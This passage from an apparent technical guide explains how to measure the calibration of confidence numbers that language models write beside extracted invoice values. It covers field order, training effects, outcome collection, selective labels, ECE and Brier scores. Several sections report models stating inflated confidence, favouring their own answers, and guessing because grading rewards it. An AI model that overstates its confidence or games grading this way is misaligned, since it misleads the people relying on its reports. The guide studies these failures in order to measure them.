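The same new name in the enforced schema helped one model by 8 points and hurt another by 12. Repeating it in the prompt turned Llama's loss into a gain and the smaller Qwen's gain into a loss. These results don't show a general rule for which wording works best.

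The study measured accuracy and did not include a confidence field, so it doesn't show how much the numbers would change if `confidence` were renamed `p_total_matches_print`. But the mechanism is the same, because the model reads either name immediately before it writes the number. A team that renames the field should treat this as a change to the prompt and check the scores again.

### Numbers written before the answer

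The order of the fields determines what the number can depend on. If the confidence comes after the value, the model chooses it from

p(c | invoice, instructions, value),

and if it comes before the value, from

p(c | invoice, instructions).

Suppose that on one badly printed invoice the model writes the correct total, 4,310.00, in seven runs out of ten and 3,410.00 in the other three. If the total comes before the confidence number, the model could write 0.9 after the right total and 0.4 after the wrong one. If the confidence number comes first, the model must write it before either total exists, so the best it can do is 0.7, its overall chance of being right on this invoice. The confidence number may then even affect the total, because it is already in the text when the model writes the total.

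A model that reasons before it writes the record may already have reached a total, in which case the order of the fields matters less. How much the order changes measured calibration has to be tested separately.

A forecast of this kind can do very well in a test. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers, and scored every answer only by how easy its question was. The scores had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though right and wrong answers to the same question always received the same score. A payment team could use such a score to identify difficult invoices, but not to choose between two candidate totals for the same invoice.

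Putting the answer first doesn't guarantee that the number will depend on it. The same study sampled ten answers to each real question from 11 models and compared their verbalized confidence. On a set of science questions, answers with different meanings differed in confidence by only about 3 points more than reworded versions of the same answer did. On PopQA, they differed by 7 points more. At most one of two contradictory answers to a factual question can be right, so a useful score should usually separate them by more than this.

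### Wording and scale

Small changes to the wording of the task instructions may barely affect the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten versions of the instructions, replacing "answer the question" with phrases such as "provide an answer to the question". On the same two question sets, the standard deviation of verbalized confidence across versions was only 0.01 to 0.02, as long as the answer kept its meaning. These were mild paraphrases. Changing the request for confidence itself can have a larger effect, as it did in the fog experiment.

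Karmakar and Chatterjee compared a request for confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 with a question asking for a percentage from 0 to 100. On a hard multiple-choice test, all five of their main models were overconfident under both versions. For four of the five, changing the version shifted the measured overconfidence by less than 10 points. The scale therefore doesn't explain the overconfidence, but a cutoff chosen on one scale still may not work on the other.

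### The usual values

Numbers in confidence fields tend to be high and round. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues reported that most stated confidences fell between 80 and 100 percent, often at multiples of five. They suggested that models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence. People rarely call themselves 83 percent sure, so a model trained on their writing would have few examples of that phrasing.

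Newer models that reason before answering show a similar concentration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses to each of a set of maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses had a confidence below 0.5. Most of the numbers were at a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones. In Qwen, this concentration persisted through training that rewarded calibration.

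If a model's stated confidence stays high while the difficulty changes, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will depend mostly on the task. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, models answered 16 to 29 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier tasks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and sometimes better.

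The same could happen with invoices. If a model writes 0.95 almost every time, its overconfidence will grow as the pages get harder to read.

### How training can produce high numbers

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six models before and after post-training. They also ran each post-trained model with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages.

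For every question, they asked for a confidence percentage for each of the four options in turn. The table gives the expected calibration error:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
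| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The errors are large partly because three of every four options are wrong, which gives an overconfident model many chances to be badly wrong, but the comparison across each row is still fair. All six models were worse calibrated after post-training, while the effect of the chat format varied. The base models weren't well calibrated on this task either, so post-training can't fully explain the errors.

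One possible cause is training on human preferences. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not those responses are correct. Training with such a reward model would push the language model towards writing "95" rather than "60" after the same answer.

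*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost 1 point, the same 30 percent guess would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" would be the better choice.

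This argument better explains why a model might fill in a total it can't read than why it would write 0.95 beside that total. A grader that checks only the total gives the same score whether the confidence field contains 0.30 or 0.95. Such grading neither raises the confidence number nor corrects it, so a tendency to write high numbers that comes from imitation or from a reward model's preferences would persist.

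### Confidence in the model's own answers

Models also tend to report higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They put the same answer in the assistant's message in one version, as if the model had given it, and in the user's message in the other.

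Across the six open models, the average stated percentage on MMLU was 18 points higher for the assistant's version. The difference was 27 points when the models chose from a verbal scale running from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. It was 16 points when the researchers used the token probability that the answer was true. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding differences were 11, 22 and 8 points. The difference varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

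The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn, so the models didn't choose the answers in this test. The answer's position in the conversation therefore raised the confidence, perhaps helped by small differences in wording, since one request said "your answer" and the other "the answer". The effect was smaller but still present on maths problems and on questions about common misconceptions. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

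Exactly one option is correct, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100 percent. Depending on how the researchers asked, their total averaged 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135 to 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Zhao and colleagues instead kept the answer in the assistant's message and replaced its text. Confidence fell in the cases they had selected. A model may therefore give an answer higher confidence both because it appears under the assistant's name and because it is the answer the model would have written.

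A confidence field in an extraction record has both disadvantages, since the model writes the number in the same reply as the value it just produced. A developer can avoid the first by sending the finished record back in a new request, as part of the user's message, and asking how likely each value is to match the invoice. The model may still favour a value it would have extracted itself, and it may find a misread digit just as convincing the second time.

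## Collecting outcomes that the model did not generate

One way to find out whether an invoice total is right is to pay two clerks to read the invoice without seeing the model's value or score. This is expensive, but cheaper software checks can't replace it as the source of outcomes in a test of the confidence field. Schema validation, an added `is_correct` field, and asking the model to check its own work can each miss the errors that the test is supposed to count.

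### Valid records with wrong contents

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured how far validity and correctness can diverge. The task was to turn a customer's restaurant order into a record that software could execute. Li wrote 300 test orders from templates, with a menu of seven items, and coded the correct record for each by hand without using a model. A record counted as correct only if it made the right decision (accept, ask for clarification or refuse on safety grounds) and had exactly the right items and dietary constraints. With the schema enforced, the four models produced these percentages:

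| Model | Valid under the schema | Correct | Accepted an order that should not go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

A customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen produced a valid record with avocado in both. Gemma also produced a valid record when it accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy.

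The orders were deliberately tricky and the marking was strict, so these results don't estimate how often a real restaurant would get orders wrong. But a team that used validity as its outcome would have given all four models the same perfect mark. Larger tests on ordinary extraction also show higher validity than accuracy, though the gap is smaller. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found near-perfect schema compliance, but the best model got only 83.0 percent of values exactly right on text and 67.2 percent on text taken from scanned pages.

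### Verdicts from the same model

The model fills in an `is_correct` field after reading the same page and producing the same value, so if it misread a smudged 3 as an 8, it will probably write `true`. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 totals match the print, and the model writes `true` for 930 of those and for 50 of the 60 wrong ones. According to this field, 98 percent of the totals are correct, so an average confidence of 0.98 would look calibrated even though it is 4 points too high.

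Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how errors in the outcomes affect AUROC. If the errors are independent of the confidence score, AUROC becomes noisy and can move towards 0.5, but it doesn't favour any particular score. If the errors are correlated with the score, AUROC is consistently too high or too low, and collecting more outcomes doesn't help. They warn that using the same model to judge answers and supply the confidence scores could inflate AUROC this way, although the judges in their tests made relatively few errors.

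Asking the model again doesn't provide an independent check on its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Invoice totals are much easier than these questions, so that rate won't apply to them, but Jin and colleagues saw the same kind of repeated error on invoices.

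### Where outcomes can come from

A team that processes invoices has five realistic sources of outcomes. The entries below are rough guides, and the right source depends on which event the confidence number refers to.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label records from scratch | High | Days | Fatigue and differing conventions |
| A clerk checks values against the source document | Medium | Hours to days | Covers only what the page prints |
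| Reconciliation with purchase orders or supplier statements | Low once set up | Days to weeks | Covers only records that have a counterpart |
| Reversals and complaints | Almost nothing | Weeks to months | Misses errors that nobody notices |
| A different model as judge, checked against people | Low per record, plus the human labels | Minutes | Accepts plausible wrong values |

*Expert labels* are more independent if the experts can't see the model's answer, since a person shown "4,310.00" may read the page with that number in mind. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) took this precaution when auditing a system that labels scientific papers. Using several labellers also lets researchers measure disagreement. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, had three people independently judge fields extracted from shop receipts. Their agreement was 0.83 on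 a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

If the confidence number is meant to be the probability that an extracted value matches the printed one, the natural check is to compare the value with the source document. Most of the work is finding the value on the page. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested whether extraction systems could point to the evidence for each value. The best system scored 84.9 percent at identifying the page but only 46.4 percent at identifying the exact words, so someone checking a value would often still have to search the page.

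*Reconciliation* can test whether the company owes the amount, but only if it compares the amount with a figure that someone entered independently. If the software copied the extracted total into the ledger, the two will match even when the total is wrong.

*Reversals and complaints* help find individual errors but are a poor way to estimate how many there are. A supplier will probably complain about being underpaid but may not report an overpayment.

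People also make labelling errors, and models can help find them. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), a study of questions about company filings, flagged a label when every model configuration agreed on a different answer. A person then read the filing and decided whether to correct the label. Such flags are often false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used an automatic verifier to check about 1,000 flagged answers in cybersecurity tests. The verifier found the published answer wrong in 23.8 percent of cases and correct in 65.4 percent.

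Rechecking only the disagreements biases the results in the model's favor, because it can change a model's "wrong" to "right" but never finds cases where the clerk and the model made the same mistake. A team should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

### Using another model as judge

A judge from a different developer will still share some of the extractor's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and more often when both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

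Part of the problem may be that models favour their own answers, a bias that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures in models acting as judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that a model's wrong answers tend to come from difficult questions, on which it would also misjudge another model's answers. Using a different model as the judge removes any favouritism, but the questions are still difficult. A barely legible total, for example, is hard for every model to read.

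People can measure a judge's errors on a labelled sample and correct for them. If θ is the true share of correct values, s the share of correct values that the judge accepts and α the share of wrong values that it accepts, then the share it accepts overall is

q = sθ + α(1 − θ), so θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

Suppose the judge accepts 98 percent of correct totals and 40 percent of wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 totals are right, it accepts 882 of the right ones and 40 of the 100 wrong ones, or 922 in all. Treating its verdicts as correct would give an error rate of 7.8 percent. The formula gives (0.922 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.90, which is the true accuracy.

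The correction also needs human labels, often more than a direct audit would. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model. Correcting the judge's verdicts would have taken fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only 6 of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken about four times as many labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 was right on most questions, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer. On questions with images, the correction saved no labels for any pair.

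These results don't rule out a judge that is much better at finding errors, and checking a total against a page may be easier than marking an exam. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a sufficiently accurate judge, once corrected, can give more precise estimates than human labels alone. But s and α may differ between extraction models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one correction between models without justification. They may also differ between high and low confidence scores. If so, a single correction would fix the average accuracy but still distort the calibration. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human auditing as the default when the budget allows, because its validity depends on a sampling plan that the evaluator controls.

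### The matching rule is part of the event

Someone also has to decide when two values count as the same. Jin and colleagues publish their rules with a version number. They treat two amounts as equal if the difference is half a cent or less. For names and identifiers, they ignore accents, capitals, spaces and punctuation. "INV-20817" therefore matches "inv 20817", but "Halden Paper Ltd" doesn't match "Halden Paper Limited".

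Their date rule is looser. It accepts two dates that share at least two numbers, in any order. This handles the many date formats on real invoices, but it also treats 3 April and 4 March of the same year as equal. Read literally, the rule also matches 14 August 2026 with 14 September 2026, because they share the day and the year. A company that schedules payments by due date would need a stricter rule.

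Changing the rule changes the measured calibration even if the model's output stays the same. Suppose a model extracts 500 vendor names with a confidence of 0.92 each:

| Rule for a match | Names that match | Share | The score of 0.92 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical characters | 410 | 82% | 10 points too high |
| Ignore capitals and punctuation | 455 | 91% | 1 point too high |
| Also treat "Ltd" and "Limited" as equal | 480 | 96% | 4 points too low |

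Each of the three rules defines a different event. The first is appropriate if the name has to match a supplier database character for character, while the third is closer to what is needed if a clerk only has to recognise the supplier.

An automatic rule can also be too strict and mark correct values as errors. Gurram's main collection had 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts, and automatic matching marked 49.0 percent of them correct. People checked a sample and found that 21 percent of the supposed errors were correct. If that share held throughout the collection, the true accuracy would be about 60 percent. They found no errors that the matching had marked correct, so thresholds based on these labels would be too cautious, which is safer than being too lenient.

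The marking rule can also change which confidence method looks best. Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods and varied only how they marked the answers, and the ranking changed. Some marking rules, based on word overlap with a reference answer, favoured short answers. Some confidence methods also gave short answers higher confidence, so they looked better than they were. Even answer length, used as a confidence score, did well under these rules, but it came last when a language model marked the answers.

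### Selective labelling

Most teams get their outcomes from the review queue. The software accepts records above the threshold, clerks check the rest, and their corrections become labelled examples. These examples include no accepted records, so they give no direct evidence about the errors that get through.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which researchers have studied since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, and those patients are not a random sample.

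In a hypothetical case, payment software processes 1,000 records, accepts 800 and sends 200 to clerks, who find errors in 50. If nobody checks the accepted records, anywhere from 0 to 800 of them could be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. Choi and colleagues give the general form of these bounds. The 25 percent error rate among the reviewed records can't be assumed to hold for the accepted ones, because the software accepted those for their higher scores.

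The solution is to audit a random sample of the accepted records. Suppose the company checks 200 of the 800 and finds 16 errors.

| Group | Records | Checked | Errors found | Records each check represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 200 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 66 | | 114 |

The estimated error rate is 114 out of 1,000, or 11.4 percent. Pooling the labelled records would give a higher rate, 66 out of 400 or 16.5 percent, because reviewed records make up half of the labelled set but only a fifth of all records.

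The general formula is

error rate = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ / rᵢ,

where N is the number of records in the whole population, eᵢ is 1 if labelled record i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and rᵢ is the probability that the company would check that record. Here r is 0.25 for accepted records and 1 for reviewed ones. The company needs to store r with each outcome, since it can't be recovered later if the audit rate changes.

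Any measure of calibration across both groups needs the same weights. Suppose the scores average 0.95 for accepted records, which are right 92 percent of the time, and 0.70 for reviewed records, which are right 75 percent of the time. Over all 1,000 records, the average score is 0.90 and the accuracy is 88.6 percent, so the scores are slightly too high. In the pooled set, the average score is 0.825 and the accuracy is 83.5 percent, so the scores appear slightly too low, and a team that relied on that set would raise the scores when it should lower them.

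Accepted records have to be selected for the audit by random number, because the weights are meaningless if clerks pick the records that look suspicious. Banks may already have the data, since Jin and colleagues say that banks' mandatory sample checks include automatically approved items.

Confidence scores can help to plan the audit even if they are badly calibrated. A team can divide the records into bands by score, sample at random within each band and weight each band's results by its size. In simulations with GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, Choi and colleagues estimated overall accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equally from each band, but 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to the size of the band, because most answers were in the highest band. A team that wants to test calibration at low scores will still need extra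 checks there, which will make the overall estimate somewhat less precise.

### How many outcomes are enough

An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p and records are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 records and an error rate of 1 percent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An audit of 300 records without an error therefore puts the rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The usual shortcut for this limit is 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 records without an error.

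When an audit finds errors, the confidence interval for the error rate can be wide. Gurram's annotators found 2 errors among 149 accepted fields, a rate of 1.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 4.8 percent. In the invented audit above, the same kind of calculation puts the overall error rate between about 9 and 14 percent. Calibration requires enough outcomes at each confidence level. With 50 outcomes for totals scored around 0.92, the observed accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 percentage points, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 700 outcomes.

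These figures assume that the records are independent, but fields from the same document often fail together. If each document supplies m fields and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the sample is worth less by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 19 fields per invoice and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.9. An audit of 300 fields from 16 invoices would give about as much information as 158 independent fields, and finding no errors would put the error rate below about 1.9 percent, not 1 percent. Gurram measured design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 on receipts and forms, so the effective sample was roughly half the apparent one. For the same number of checks, sampling a few fields from many invoices gives more information than checking every field on a few.

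### When the decision changes the outcome

The company's response to a score can affect what happens to the invoice. In the invented case, clerks correct the 50 wrong totals in the queue before the company pays them. About 64 wrong totals remain among the accepted records, and the company later reverses, say, 12 of those payments. If the outcome is a reversal, the rate is 0 percent for reviewed invoices and 1.5 percent for accepted ones, so the invoices with low confidence would appear to be the safest.

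This is easy to avoid if the event is that the value matches the printed page. The company can store the model's original value and compare it with the page, regardless of what the clerk does next. It is harder if the event depends on the decision. A payment can't be reversed if the company never pays the invoice, and paying doubtful invoices at random to see which payments are reversed would be a bad idea.

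Outcomes can be harder to collect in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studied predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable outcome. For patients whose outcomes were uncertain, it used experts' estimates of what would have happened. These estimates are imperfect, but leaving those patients out would have biased the evaluation.

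Decisions can also change future cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines settings where a deployed model affects both which outcomes are observed and how people behave later. A supplier whose photographed invoices always clear late might switch to PDFs, and the old test results would no longer describe that supplier's invoices.

### Splitting the data

A team may use its outcomes to correct the scores, choose a threshold and test the result, but if it uses the same outcomes for all three, the test will be too favourable. Gurram trained a flexible model to score fields and aimed for an error rate of at most 10 percent among accepted fields. When Gurram used the same fields to train the model and choose the threshold, the software accepted 41.6 percent of new fields, but 12.7 percent of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95 percent of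 repeated trials. When Gurram used separate documents for the two steps, the software accepted 26.6 percent of new fields, with an error rate of 9.2 percent. Reusing the same fields with a much simpler scoring model gave an error rate of 10.5 percent, only slightly above the target, so a team may not notice the mistake until it adopts a more flexible model.

All fields from one document belong in the same part of the data, either training or test. If the vendor name from a faint scan is in the training part and the total from that scan is in the test part, the test no longer measures performance on new documents. Copies of an invoice that a supplier sends twice also belong together.

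The test part should also come from a later period than the rest, because the company will use the scores on future invoices. It could correct the scores on invoices from January to April, choose the threshold on May's and test on June's. A random split would mix all six months and hide any change between them. If the outcome is a reversal within 90 days, the June test can't finish until the end of September. Before then, some payments would count as successes even though they could still be reversed.

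### When to repeat the test

A new model version, prompt, schema or kind of input requires a new test. On the same collection of receipts, Gurram measured an AUROC of 0.845 for the verbalized confidence of Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.610 for that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which used only 13 different confidence values. Much of the gap arose because the two models filled in different fields. On the fields that both models filled in, the figures were 0.691 and 0.621. A company that switched between the models would still see the full difference in AUROC.

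The test is worth running even when overall accuracy is unchanged, because accuracy on particular kinds of input can still change. When Li enforced the schema instead of only describing it in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's overall success rose from 31.7 to 36.0 percent, a change that could be due to chance. But its success rose from 20 to 63 percent on orders that left out an ingredient, and fell from 13 percent to zero on orders where a change applied to only some of the items. Each category had 30 orders, so the sizes of these two changes are imprecise.

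Teams need to record the exact model version with every result. The runs Ding analysed lacked this information and nobody could recover it, so Ding had to repeat part of the comparison with a recorded version. Inputs can change without a new release, for example when a new supplier starts sending photographs, so teams should keep auditing a small random sample every month.

Retesting costs less if the clerks write down the correct value instead of only marking the model's value right or wrong. The company can then run a new model on the same invoices and compare its output with the stored values, or apply a new matching rule, without paying anyone to read the pages again. It will still need recent invoices, because incoming invoices gradually become less like the stored ones.

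## Measuring calibration and discrimination

Once a team has collected outcomes, it can put its test data in a table where each row has the score the model wrote for one record, and a 1 if the event happened or a 0 if it didn't. The standard measures of calibration and discrimination need only these two columns, plus a weight for each row if the team checked some kinds of record more often than others. Which set of scores ranks best can depend on the measure used.

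Suppose clerks have checked 1,000 invoice totals and found that 800 match the printed page. The company is comparing two invented scores for these totals:

- *Score A* is 0.80 for every total.
- *Score B* is 0.99 for 700 totals, of which 679 are correct, and 0.70 for the other 300, of which 121 are correct.

Score A is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify which totals are wrong. Score B is too high at both levels, but a clerk who checks only the 300 totals scored 0.70 will find 179 of the 200 errors.

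### Counting the values

An evaluator should start by listing the distinct values in the confidence field and how often each occurs. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. The models used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

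Sometimes a confidence rating depends more on the model than on the case. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), models from three providers marked 153 assignments and rated their confidence in each mark. Claude's ratings averaged 60, GPT's 77 and Gemini's 88, with standard deviations of only 3 to 5.4 points. Claude's confidence did not correlate with the size of its marking errors, while Gemini and GPT were slightly more confident when their errors were larger. The study left the ratings out of its analysis.

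A nearly constant confidence field also makes later measurements less reliable. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models put 87 to 97 percent of their answers at the top of the scale. Their AUROC was still 0.53 to 0.68, but that ranking came from the remaining 3 to 13 percent of answers, which would be only 30 to 130 records in a test of 1,000.

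### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated confidence on the horizontal axis against the observed share of correct records on the vertical axis. A calibrated score lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. Each point needs a confidence interval, because a small group can be far from the diagonal by chance. These are the points for the two scores:

| Score | Stated | Records | Correct | Observed | 95% interval |
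|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% | 77.4–82.4% |
| B | 0.99 | 700 | 679 | 97.0% | 95.5–98.0% |
| B | 0.70 | 300 | 121 | 40.3% | 34.9–46.0% |

Both intervals for B exclude the stated value, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The gap at 0.70 is much larger and would be the first to investigate.

The intervals are calculated as if the records were independent. If the test includes several fields from each invoice, the evaluator can resample whole invoices with replacement a thousand times and recompute the result for each sample. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these results. The same method works for every measure below.

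The diagram can mislead if it doesn't show how many records are behind each point. Karmakar and Chatterjee required only five answers for a group to be plotted. With four correct answers out of five, the confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 38 to 96 percent. The diagram also doesn't show whether a score is useful for ranking. Score A is useless for ranking, but its diagram looks ideal because it is a single point on the diagonal.

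### Expected calibration error

ECE summarises the diagram in one number. The evaluator sorts the N records into groups of similar scores. If group k has nₖ records, an average score of cₖ and a share correct of aₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|.

Score A has an ECE of 0. For score B, it is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.297, or about 0.103. Someone who chose by ECE alone would choose A, even though it can't be used to identify any of the wrong totals.

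ECE also ignores the direction of the error. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models and measured each answer's token probability twice, after the bare question and after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average ECE was almost the same, 0.309 and 0.308. But the average score was 0.149 after the bare question, mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always too high. The scores after the original prompt also separated correct from incorrect answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.757 against 0.568.

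Reporting the *signed gap*, the average score minus the accuracy, next to ECE solves this. B's signed gap is 0.903 − 0.800 = +0.103, which equals its ECE because both of B's errors are in the same direction. A signed gap near zero with a large ECE would mean the score is too high in some score ranges and too low in others.

#### Bins

Most studies group scores into ten bins of equal width, and errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose a model writes 0.91 on 500 records, of which 99 percent are correct, and 0.99 on another 500, of which 91 percent are correct. The scores rank the two groups in the wrong order, but both values fall in the top bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two values fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.08.

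Bin edges matter too, because models favour round numbers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) includes the upper edge in each bin, so 0.90 goes in the same bin as 0.85. A program that includes the lower edge would put 0.90 with 0.95. Another common choice is bins with equal numbers of records, and *ObjexMT* (2025) reports both kinds for a confidence field in JSON. But equal numbers are impossible when 700 of 1,000 records have the same score. If a field takes only a couple of dozen values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin and merge only the rare ones.

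#### Sample size

ECE is biased upwards in small samples, because it counts every random gap as an error. In a group of n records with a true accuracy of a, the average random gap is about

0.8 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1 will still have a measured ECE of about 0.10 with 100 records, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.08 from 100 records is therefore no evidence that such a score is miscalibrated. Score B's records fall into two large groups, which would produce an ECE of only about 0.01 by chance, so most of its measured 0.103 is real miscalibration.

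Using more bins reveals more of the errors that would cancel out within a wider bin, but it leaves fewer records in each bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size, and *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derived such an optimum from theory. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of bins for a version of ECE near the cube root of the sample size. This rule gives 10 bins for 1,000 records and 20 for 8,000.

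Other estimators reduce the bias directly. *V-ECE* (2026) learns the pattern of miscalibration on one part of the data and measures it on another, so a badly learned pattern can only lower the estimate. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) corrects the bias in a version of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

The choice of ECE estimator may matter less than other choices. When Kim and Kang compared verbalized confidence with token probability, changing the estimator moved the difference in ECE by at most 0.027. Changing the rule for what counts as a correct answer moved the difference by 0.181 when they read the token probability after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when they read it after the original prompt.

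### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score c and the outcome y:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Score A has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160, and score B has one of 0.119. Lower is better, so B does better on this measure even though it is miscalibrated.

Splitting the Brier score into three parts explains why. If a is the overall accuracy and every record in a group has the same score, then

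Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first part, *reliability*, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, *resolution*, is the credit for separating records into groups with different accuracy. The third, *base-rate uncertainty*, depends only on how often the values are correct.

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
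| A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.160 | 0.119 |

(The parts for B add up to 0.119 before rounding.) B gains more from separating the records than it loses by overstating both levels. The reliability penalty is the easier part to fix, because recalibration can remove it without new information about the invoices.

The square root of the reliability part is the root-mean-square calibration error, which *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports as its calibration error. For B it is 0.163, while the ECE is 0.103. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does, so values of the two measures in the same table would not be comparable.

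#### Why stating the true probability is the best strategy

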